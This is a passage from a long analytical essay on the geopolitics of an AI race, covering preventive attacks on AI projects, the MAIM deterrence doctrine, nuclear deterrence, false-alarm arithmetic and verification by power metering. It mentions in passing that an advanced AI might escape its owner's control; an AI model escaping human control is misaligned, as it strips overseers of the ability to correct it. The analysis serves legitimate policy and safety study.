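Multiplying s by d assumes that a strike is as likely to stop a dangerous project as a harmless one. Dangerous projects may well be harder to stop, because a project advanced enough to threaten a nuclear arsenal probably has more sites, more guards and more copies of its models than one that was going to fail anyway. If a strike works half the time on average but only 30 per cent of the time against dangerous projects, the left side falls to 6 and the advantage disappears.

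The rival will also respond. If a strike fails, the victim may rebuild in secret, convinced that the attacker is an enemy. If this doubles d to 0.4, the attacker's expected loss becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 + 6 = 26, which is worse than the 20 it faced before. A successful strike may only delay the project, so the attacker may have to strike again. Five strikes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, carry a combined chance of about 23 per cent. The value of s therefore depends on how long the damage would last.

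A rival that foresees the attack may hide its project or strike first. Powell shows that preemptive war can arise from the same commitment problem, because a state that waits gives its opponent a chance to attack by surprise. Game-theoretic models of the AI race try to account for such reactions, which a formula for a single decision cannot capture.

The formula also compares a strike only with doing nothing. If extra submarines and better command links would halve d at a cost of 3, the expected loss would be 13, and the state would do better to build them than to attack. Waiting also has some value because the project may stall, but it may instead advance past the point at which a strike would work.

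Finally, the formula treats the state as one person. Powell notes that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would help the faction stay in office.

### The RAND assessment

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, weigh many of the same considerations without quantifying them. RAND published their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They leave aside whether AGI is technically feasible and examine how continued rapid progress towards it would affect international stability. Their answer depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research.

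Their first variable is the shift in power that leaders expect. A state that is behind may think it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but it may fear falling behind permanently if AI systems improve themselves and quickly change the military balance. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI on the battlefield would meet many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult, and that preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers share this view.

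Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is more likely to work if AGI depends on enormous amounts of computing power at a few sites, because the attacker then has obvious targets. They recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no small group of sites is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. This advice conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' warning against fortification. Both could be right, because a finished network of protected sites may discourage an attack, while the start of construction gives a rival a reason to attack sooner.

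The third variable is the harm an attack could bring on the attacker, and the gravest harm would come from escalation. Leaders would have to believe they could use force without starting a general war, which might cause the destruction they were trying to avoid.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict, as well as open war, so this variable includes the bad peace that Fearon describes. It helps explain why the same technology would alarm some governments more than others. An American AGI might leave Britain and China equally far behind, but Britain would be much less likely to attack American data centres because it doesn't expect conflict with the United States.

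Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" then, they write. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI, because teaching leaders how powerful it may become could also make them more willing to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-titled notice of a related paper, suggests that uncertainty could either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

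After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. Patell and Guest place the two works at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict.

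The finding about monopolies fits the theory, because a country that alone has AGI expects its advantage to shrink when others catch up. That makes it a declining state in Fearon's sense, even though it is the strongest. It would know that the technology works, might have better means of attack, and might have less to fear from retaliation. In the worked example, d and s would rise and e would fall. Attacking a rival whose nuclear forces remained secure would still be dangerous.

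The low estimate is a judgement based on scenarios, since there is no record of states competing over AGI. It also covers only war, so a government could accept it and still expect covert sabotage.

### War over a seemingly harmless activity

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similarly skeptical conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) by considering how the decision would look to political leaders. Two of the three had written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nations have an incentive to wage war if they believe AGI will give an adversary a decisive strategic advantage. The 2026 paper examines whether governments would act on that incentive, and treats war as one of three dangers, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of AI.

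Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with the other over "ostensibly harmless activity". A government that bombed a data centre would have to explain to its public and allies why it had risked a nuclear war.

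The argument from disbelief is weaker now that the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, although agreeing to talk does not mean that either expects an AI that could disarm a nuclear state. The argument from nuclear risk is stronger, and it does not depend on what leaders believe about the technology.

Rendall and colleagues make an exception for leaders who believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Such leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be especially likely to do so if the rival's best AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion caused by a fast intelligence recursion. The Cuban comparison supports their point only in part, because President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and chose a naval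 blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted.

Even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis that has already begun. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may believe that it would win.

They also worry that an AI race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan and its chip industry and make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

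## Fear of disarmament compared with fear of dominance

Leaders who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI might fear several different things. Disarmament fear is the belief that the rival's AI will make their country's nuclear retaliation fail. Dominance fear is the belief that the AI will bring the rival overwhelming economic, conventional or political power, even if nuclear retaliation still works. Leaders might also fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. One government could easily hold all three fears at once, but the fears imply different targets and dates for an attack, and a measure that eased one might not ease the others.

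### Two tiers of advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the military advantages that AI could bring into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its opponents, although the opponents' nuclear weapons would still work. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that burn out electronics, and much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. Besides the transparent ocean and missile shield described earlier, it might use AI-generated deceptions so elaborate that an enemy could no longer tell what was happening.

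Some weapons could belong to both tiers. A cyberattack that shut down a country's electricity and telephone networks might also cut links that carry launch orders, and the country's leaders might not know which effect the attacker intended.

Hendrycks and colleagues make little use of the distinction in arguing for MAIM. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which covers both tiers, and they compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But unlike a state whose nuclear arsenal survives, the Aztecs could not have destroyed Spain's cities after losing the war at home.

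Delaney also combines the two fears. In his version of the argument, China expects to be "near-totally disempowered", meaning either that the Communist Party falls or that China is no longer a great power. The United States would probably have to neutralise China's nuclear weapons before it could overthrow the party by force, but China could stop being a great power even if all its missiles still worked.

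### What each fear would lead a state to do

| | Disarmament fear | Dominance fear | Fear of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that AI is helping the rival find submarines, stop missiles or break command links | A growing lead in AI, wealth or conventional weapons | A project nearing AI that its builders may be unable to control |
| Timing | Before the means of disarming are ready | No fixed date | Before the system runs or spreads |
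| Targets | The AI project, or the sensors and weapons that depend on it | The wider AI industry, including chips and electricity | Any such project, even an ally's |
| What would remove the fear | Better-protected nuclear forces | Catching up, or a share in the technology | Proof of control, or a halt that binds everyone |

Fear of disarmament gives a state a deadline for attacking. If it bombed a rival's data centre today, it would rely on its own nuclear weapons to limit the reprisal, since the rival would not want to lose its cities over a data centre. Once the rival could disarm it, the state would lose that protection. A government would therefore attack for this reason only if it trusted its deterrent now but expected to stop trusting it soon. If it thinks the deterrent will last, it has no need to attack, and if it thinks the deterrent has already gone, an attack could be suicidal.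 The government can also strengthen its nuclear forces instead, which does not require the rival's consent.

Fear of dominance does not give leaders a deadline for attacking the way fear of disarmament does. A country with secure retaliation can attack next year under the same protection it has this year, and economic leads usually take years to build. A fast intelligence recursion would come closest to creating a deadline, if leaders believed that it would make a small lead permanent within months. More submarines would not remove the fear of dominance, because a country can have an invulnerable deterrent and still be poor and outgunned. To remove that fear, the country would have to catch up, steal the technology or persuade its rival to share it.

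Burdette and Demelash consider a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI the more likely attacker. Such a state would also have a version of this fear, and better protection for its rival's forces would not remove it.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a runaway AI would threaten not only rivals but also the allies of the country that built it. A promise of good intentions would not calm this fear, because the builders could be sincere and still lose control. An attack motivated by this fear would also have to come early. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes assumes that other countries can detect and stop AI progress at some level before it leads to something smarter.

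A government with this fear would have reason to restrain its own project too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. A government that feared only American dominance might prefer to slow the Americans and take the lead itself.

However, competition could make officials less cautious about losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who took such risks with their own AI would evidently fear dominance more than loss of control, whatever reasons they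 gave for attacking a rival's.

### Fearon's case that the deterrent would survive

Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. That would require either a first strike that left the rival almost nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon expects AGI to provide neither, unless AI can also control people's minds.

Fearon starts by objecting to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore asks what a superintelligence would still struggle to do.

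An AI could not predict a properly random choice. If a general picks a plan of attack by flipping a coin in private, no AI can determine the plan before the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way. This would prevent an AI from predicting the route, but an AI that could detect the submarine's sound could still find it.

Complexity is a more general obstacle. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people all working at nearly the same time. For example, if it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only about 37 per cent. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker could not measure by how much.

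Nobody can test a disarming strike against the real target. Operators of an air traffic system, which is also enormously complex, can see every day whether it works, but planners of a nuclear strike have only simulations. These rest on guesses about an enemy that is trying to deceive the people who make them. AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that leaders could tell better forecasts from misleading ones. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer, and that decoys can make this even harder.

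Fearon concludes that the prospect of coming second does not justify preemptive attacks or an all-out arms race. If North Korea can deter countries vastly richer than itself, China or the United States could do the same after losing a race to AGI.

He accepts that AI might reduce the damage an attacker could expect from retaliation without eliminating it. Even then, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few political gains would be worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. His argument is strongest against the idea that AI would let one state confidently disarm another, and weaker as a prediction of how the threatened state would feel, since its government might panic at the prospect of losing most of its retaliatory force.

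### Temporary windows of vulnerability

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. They explain that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine sonar with magnetic detectors and satellite images of faint wakes, but it would have to search tens of millions of square miles. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose the war.

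Covering an ocean with sensors would require placing some in contested waters, where Winter-Levy expects a risk of sabotage. A state that feared for its submarines could attack the sensors. This would be a much smaller step than bombing a data centre on a nuclear power's territory, and it would address the threat more directly.

Mobile launchers are a better target for AI because searching satellite images for trucks is a familiar kind of pattern recognition. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), Winter-Levy says that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. Russia and China use such launchers and the United States does not, so fear of disarmament would be more reasonable in Moscow or Beijing than in Washington. Lalwani points out that the defenders could respond by using netting and decoys and by moving the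 launchers at night.

The danger Winter-Levy and Lalwani take most seriously is that AI could improve faster than a threatened state can adapt its forces, leaving the state vulnerable for a time even if it could eventually protect itself. The Soviet Union faced a partly similar problem between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking its submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union did not start a war to end this vulnerability, but it also had many missiles on land.

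Some windows might be invisible. A missile shield or a network of underwater sensors takes years to build and others can see it, but an AI that got more out of intelligence the United States already had might give no outward sign. A government that did not know about such a breakthrough would have no reason to attack. But once governments knew that a breakthrough could be invisible, seeing no sign of one would reassure them less.

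Analysts also disagree about how much of an arsenal a rival would have to threaten. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be catastrophic. Under the "damage limitation" view, which the US government has long held, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the Chinese government believed Washington thought this way, it might worry about an AI that could find most of its weapons, even if the AI could never find them all.

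*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) disagrees with Fearon more directly, arguing that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. It notes that military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces, and that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. The planners' interest shows that governments would value the ability to disarm a rival, but it isn't evidence that AI could provide that ability.

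### Belief and reality

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, Mueller's point about leaders' expectations still applies. The RAND collection's editors write that a disarming strike may be a "technical fantasy" but that fear of one could still lead to a preventive attack. Patell and Guest likewise expect the perceived threat to matter even if AI never provides such an advantage.

Fearon's point about testing applies to the defender as well as the attacker. An American president could not be sure that a disarming strike would work, but Chinese leaders could not prove by testing that it would fail. This uncertainty therefore reduces the fear of a disarming strike less than it reduces the likelihood of one. Still, a government would need more than a suspicion before it accepted an immediate risk of nuclear war, and its own submarine officers could give it reasons to doubt that suspicion.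 Mueller says that leaders are usually unwilling to take large risks knowingly when they go to war. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

They might come to believe it partly because of marketing. Mueller notes that dramatic claims about AGI attract investment, so AI companies have strong reasons to make them, and that the US government has little power to moderate them.

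Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but expects reality to influence them. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country becomes able to disarm another. He also thinks leaders will probably notice this. Writing in early 2026, he found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, the belief needed for an attack is currently missing, though he accepts that a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could create it.

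### Whether dominance alone would be worth a war

Hendrycks and Khoja make the fullest case that states would fight. They concede that most military inequalities are "costly but bearable", but argue that sole possession of superintelligence would be different because its owner could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Rivals could not trust the owner to use that power peacefully, so they would treat the project as an imminent threat to their existence.

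The argument depends on whether the new weapons could defeat nuclear retaliation. If they could, the threat to a rival's existence would be real, but the rival would be fearing disarmament. If they could not, their owner would still have to avoid pushing a nuclear-armed rival too far, and the inequality would look more like the bearable kind. Patell and Guest write that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way by every form of power, only by reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept.

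Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war, because its AI industry is weak and it may lose hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Yet Russia already lives with great economic inferiority. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's and says Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on issues the Russians care about. The United States and South Korea together have roughly 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and cannot make it give in either. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might create forms of pressure that bypass nuclear weapons, but says sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

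Subnuclear weapons might not bypass nuclear deterrents either. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. If other nuclear powers credibly made the same threat, a weapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would be almost as dangerous to use as a nuclear one.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for tolerating inferiority. Under the strategy of restraint they favour, the United States would worry about a gap with China only if the gap grew large enough to endanger the American homeland, which nuclear weapons protect. This advice is easier for the United States to follow than for China, which claims Taiwan and has American allies and bases near its coast.

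History offers some support for both sides. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its hold on Eastern Europe and then broke up. It still had thousands of usable warheads, but it did not attack the richer countries that had outcompeted it. Its decline came largely from within, though, so it could not have saved itself by destroying a foreign project. Mueller points to Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, after an American oil embargo threatened its war in China and its position in Asia. Japan's case shows that a state may choose a war it will probably lose rather than accept a decline it finds intolerable, but in 1941 the United States could not destroy Tokyo within hours.

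Goldstein and Salib expect that even if deterrence holds, a country with AGI might start proxy wars with impunity, which would increase the number of wars overall without making nuclear war much more likely. If America became dominant, the most serious loss for China might be that it could no longer hope to take Taiwan. A government that cared enough about such a loss might risk a war over it, but it could wait until the dispute itself reached a crisis.

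Delaney's estimates suggest that the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on what counts as one. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, so the chance of both is 42 per cent. But his definition of disempowerment includes losing great-power status, and the attacks could consist entirely of hacking. He considers missile strikes much less likely, partly because China would fear escalation.

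Fear of dominance is a better reason for sabotage than for bombing. In the earlier worked example, a loss of 40 was too small to justify a strike with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. With the other numbers unchanged, the same loss would justify sabotage that worked only three times in ten, provided the chance of nuclear war was no more than 1 per cent.

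## Whether mutual threats of sabotage would be stable

Rivals with good reason to sabotage each other's AI projects might still settle into a standoff, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. The standoff would be stable if neither side expected to gain by making a bid for superintelligence, or by attacking a rival that had not made one. Stability depends on five conditions. Both sides have to know which acts would provoke a response, and each has to be able to detect those acts by the other. The threatened response has to be believable, and it has to do the offender more harm than the act would do it good. A state that refrains also has to be safe from attack, or it gains nothing by refraining.

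| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear forbidden act | A nuclear attack | Coming too close to superintelligence, by a measure nobody has agreed |
| The ability to see it | Explosions are unmistakable, and sensors detect most launches | Each side estimates what is happening in the other's laboratories |
| A credible threat | Surviving forces can retaliate | Hackers or missiles have to stop the project, at the risk of reprisal |
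| A cost that exceeds the gain | Destroyed cities | Delay or loss of the project |
| Safety for those who comply | No attack, so no retaliation | A harmless project may look dangerous |

A state with secure nuclear forces can wait until it is certain of an attack before it retaliates, but under MAIM it has to act on an estimate of what a rival's project will become. Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first.

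In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM lacks them or has them only doubtfully. These features include a clear and visible act, certainty about who attacked, retaliation that is almost certain to get through, and weapons that do nothing until somebody launches them. An attack on an AI project might fail, the victim might rebuild elsewhere, and the AI might escape its owner's control.

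In a September 2025 reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because an attack can disable a project even if nobody knows who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and point out that nuclear deterrence has survived considerable strain on its assumptions.

They are right about a single act of sabotage, since it ruins a training run no matter who was responsible. But they also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, and covert sabotage is a poor way to warn anyone. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

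### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this is far too late to draw the line. Once a laboratory has AI systems that can do its research, the step from a permitted use, such as writing software, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short, and a rival would have to notice and respond almost at once.

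Laboratories would also approach the threshold for sabotage gradually, a pattern strategists call "salami slicing". Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more, so a rival government might never see a single step large enough to justify an attack.

MIRI doubts that moving the line back to the ability to automate research would be enough. A model trained to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so it is hard to ban one without banning the other. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they often extend them after training with further tuning or tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same predictions with less information.

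Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that states could agree on an earlier line if there were too little time. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. Similarly, courts enforce the word "reasonable" without defining it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a term as empty as "AGI" would not work as a threshold, but they expect continuing talks to make the line clearer, or the first limited attacks to show where it is if talks fail.

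Delaney gives a similar example from European airspace. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot one down.

These examples show that a vague line can work when both sides would recognise the act itself. Governments can agree that a blackout happened or that an aircraft entered foreign airspace, and argue only about how serious it was. With AI research, they may disagree about whether anything has happened. A cautious state normally stays well clear of a vague line, but that is hard when ordinary improvements to a commercial product could cross it.

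The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold could host the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja want. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way. Either government could use the planned channel for AI incidents to warn the other about a project it fears, but neither has announced what it would regard as intolerable.

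### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold, the Virginia Commonwealth University political scientist who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on observability, thinks spies would naturally watch chips, data centres and total computing power, although new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data might matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less money and hardware than its American rivals, and senior officials of two US administrations said it had surprised them.

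Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, which could happen faster than states can collect intelligence and decide what to do about it. The work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Even successful spying could cause trouble, because the methods for checking on a rival's progress are much the same as those for stealing its secrets.

A government could therefore err in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun, or it might miss a new model design that gave China a decisive lead. If each side knows that the other may attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reached a similar conclusion days after *Superintelligence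 Strategy* appeared. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

Armed forces already misread things that are easier to check than the purpose of an AI training run, such as a ship's cargo. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. An interception would not necessarily have led to the war in Biddle's headline.

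Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments that cannot see clearly would be tempted to attack early even without MAIM, which at least adds talks, inspections and an agreed ladder of responses. This reply depends on their prediction that states would attack without such a doctrine. Rendall and colleagues expect that most leaders would otherwise dismiss uncertain signs of superintelligence as science fiction. If they are right, teaching leaders to treat those signs as grounds for sabotage would create a new danger.

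### Why most alarms could be false

Some invented numbers show how quickly errors accumulate. Suppose an intelligence service examines 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are dangerous. Its method catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 of the 50 dangerous projects and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 45 of its 140 alarms are true. In terms of probabilities,

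P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The method is quite accurate, but there are so many harmless projects that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the dangerous ones. If only 1 per cent of projects were dangerous, one alarm in twelve would be true.

An alarm that is probably false can still be a reason to attack. In the earlier worked example, a strike became worthwhile once leaders put the chance that the rival would use its project to subdue them above 0.12. Suppose that a "dangerous" project here is one the rival would use in that way. Without the detector, leaders put the chance at 0.05 and do not attack. After an alarm, they put it at 0.32 and strike, although about two in three of the projects they hit will be harmless. Better intelligence can therefore lead to more attacks if it is accurate enough to raise leaders'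 estimate above the threshold but not accurate enough to reliably identify the dangerous projects.

These errors also weaken the reward for compliance. Under these assumptions, a state that follows the rules and runs a harmless project still faces a 10 per cent chance of attack, and it cannot lower that chance by behaving better.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think countries could be deterred from carrying out threats to attack AI projects. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American data centres might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

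Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as proof that vague threats can deter. But those warnings deter destructive cyberattacks on the United States, and a Chinese campaign that crippled the American AI industry might well count as one. The warnings therefore support their point about vagueness, but also make China's threat of sabotage less credible. Quiet sabotage that stayed below the American threshold would avoid this problem, but it would also do less damage.

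Rehman and colleagues call the threat unilateral and coercive, and doubt that either country could carry it out. Mazarr later restated the point, saying that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Hendrycks and colleagues had already denied advocating attacks, and compared their paper to Cold War studies of a danger that already existed. Governments may change their minds as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but until both countries do, the one whose data centre is sabotaged will probably see itself as the victim of aggression and respond accordingly.

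Another difficulty, which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise in *Against racing to AGI*, is that AI projects may become very hard to hack, perhaps because large numbers of AI systems will find and repair their software flaws. If other kinds of covert sabotage also stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI so far in a certain data centre and fires on it to uphold the rules. They still do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater.

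Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this case directly. They do write that if a state fortified its project while refusing inspections and ignoring limited attacks, others would have ample evidence of its intentions and could "consider sober next steps". But any laboratory has ordinary reasons to keep out thieves, and good security doesn't show what its owner plans to do with the AI.

The logic of MAIM favours projects that rivals can still break into. Delaney says it would suit a government in favour of MAIM to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could see into its projects and disrupt them without missiles. The same weakness might help criminals or terrorists steal a model, which *Superintelligence Strategy* is also meant to prevent. A middle level of security might keep out terrorists while letting in great powers, but only as long as the great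 powers remained much better at hacking.

### Whether the cost would exceed the gain

MIRI argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* blurs the distinction between denial and punishment, because the top of its escalation ladder includes attacks on a rival's other assets. Threats of denial tend to be more stable and less likely to escalate, but they have to make failure almost certain, and MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a determined state. If leaders believed that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the world permanently, the prospect of a delay would hardly deter them. Their rivals would then have to threaten punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

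If, as in the false-alarm example, a rival spots a bid for superintelligence 90 per cent of the time and its attack works half the time, the bid has a 55 per cent chance of not being stopped (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). A government that thought its survival depended on winning might well accept those odds.

Rehman and colleagues add that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue. They also note that a state which reaches superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack, which gives states a reason to move fast. The first argument is weaker if the red line allows most commercial AI, because a state that stops at the line then keeps a valuable industry and avoids a conflict. MIRI itself accepts that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter cautious leaders.

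Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. Its refusal to stop would also reveal its intentions. This is a good answer to the charge that the threats would achieve nothing, but it does less to show that the arrangement would be stable, since one state would still be racing while the others attacked it with increasing force.

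The outcome then depends on whether the state under attack gives way. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would do so at 60 per cent. He thinks Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but that a president might fear looking weak or might mistake Chinese threats for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Combining that 60 per cent with his 42 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack gives the whole argument about a 25 per cent chance of being true.

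The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.42 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. On Delaney's estimates, a continuing confrontation is therefore two-thirds as likely as MAIM working. He does not suggest that such a confrontation would necessarily end in nuclear war. The figures are personal judgements, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

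### What verification could improve

MIRI considers it circular to expect threats of attack to win inspections, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an activity that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual process, in which deterrence begins with each country's own spies and hackers and develops into a system of agreed inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by other researchers at MIRI, is closer to their view. It argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and that states can increase both. A little visibility might support a modest threat, which might win a little more visibility. The beginning would be the most dangerous stage, because governments would be making threats when they were most likely to misread each other.

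Some of the most useful evidence may come from electricity meters. Large training runs repeat the same cycle of computation many times, and power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for finding this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. The method detected training in almost every five-minute window when the operator made no effort to hide it. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding training and finds that concealment is expensive. However, harmless equipment with a similar cycle caused false alarms, and the meter cannot show whether people or AI systems designed the training run. The method would therefore be better suited to enforcing a limit on training than a ban on intelligence recursion.

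A second source of evidence could remove many false alarms. If the intelligence service in the example flagged projects only when a second, equally accurate method agreed with the first, it would flag about 40 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones, so about four in five alarms would be true. It would also miss about 10 dangerous projects instead of 5. The improvement depends on the two methods making different mistakes, so a second power meter would add little.

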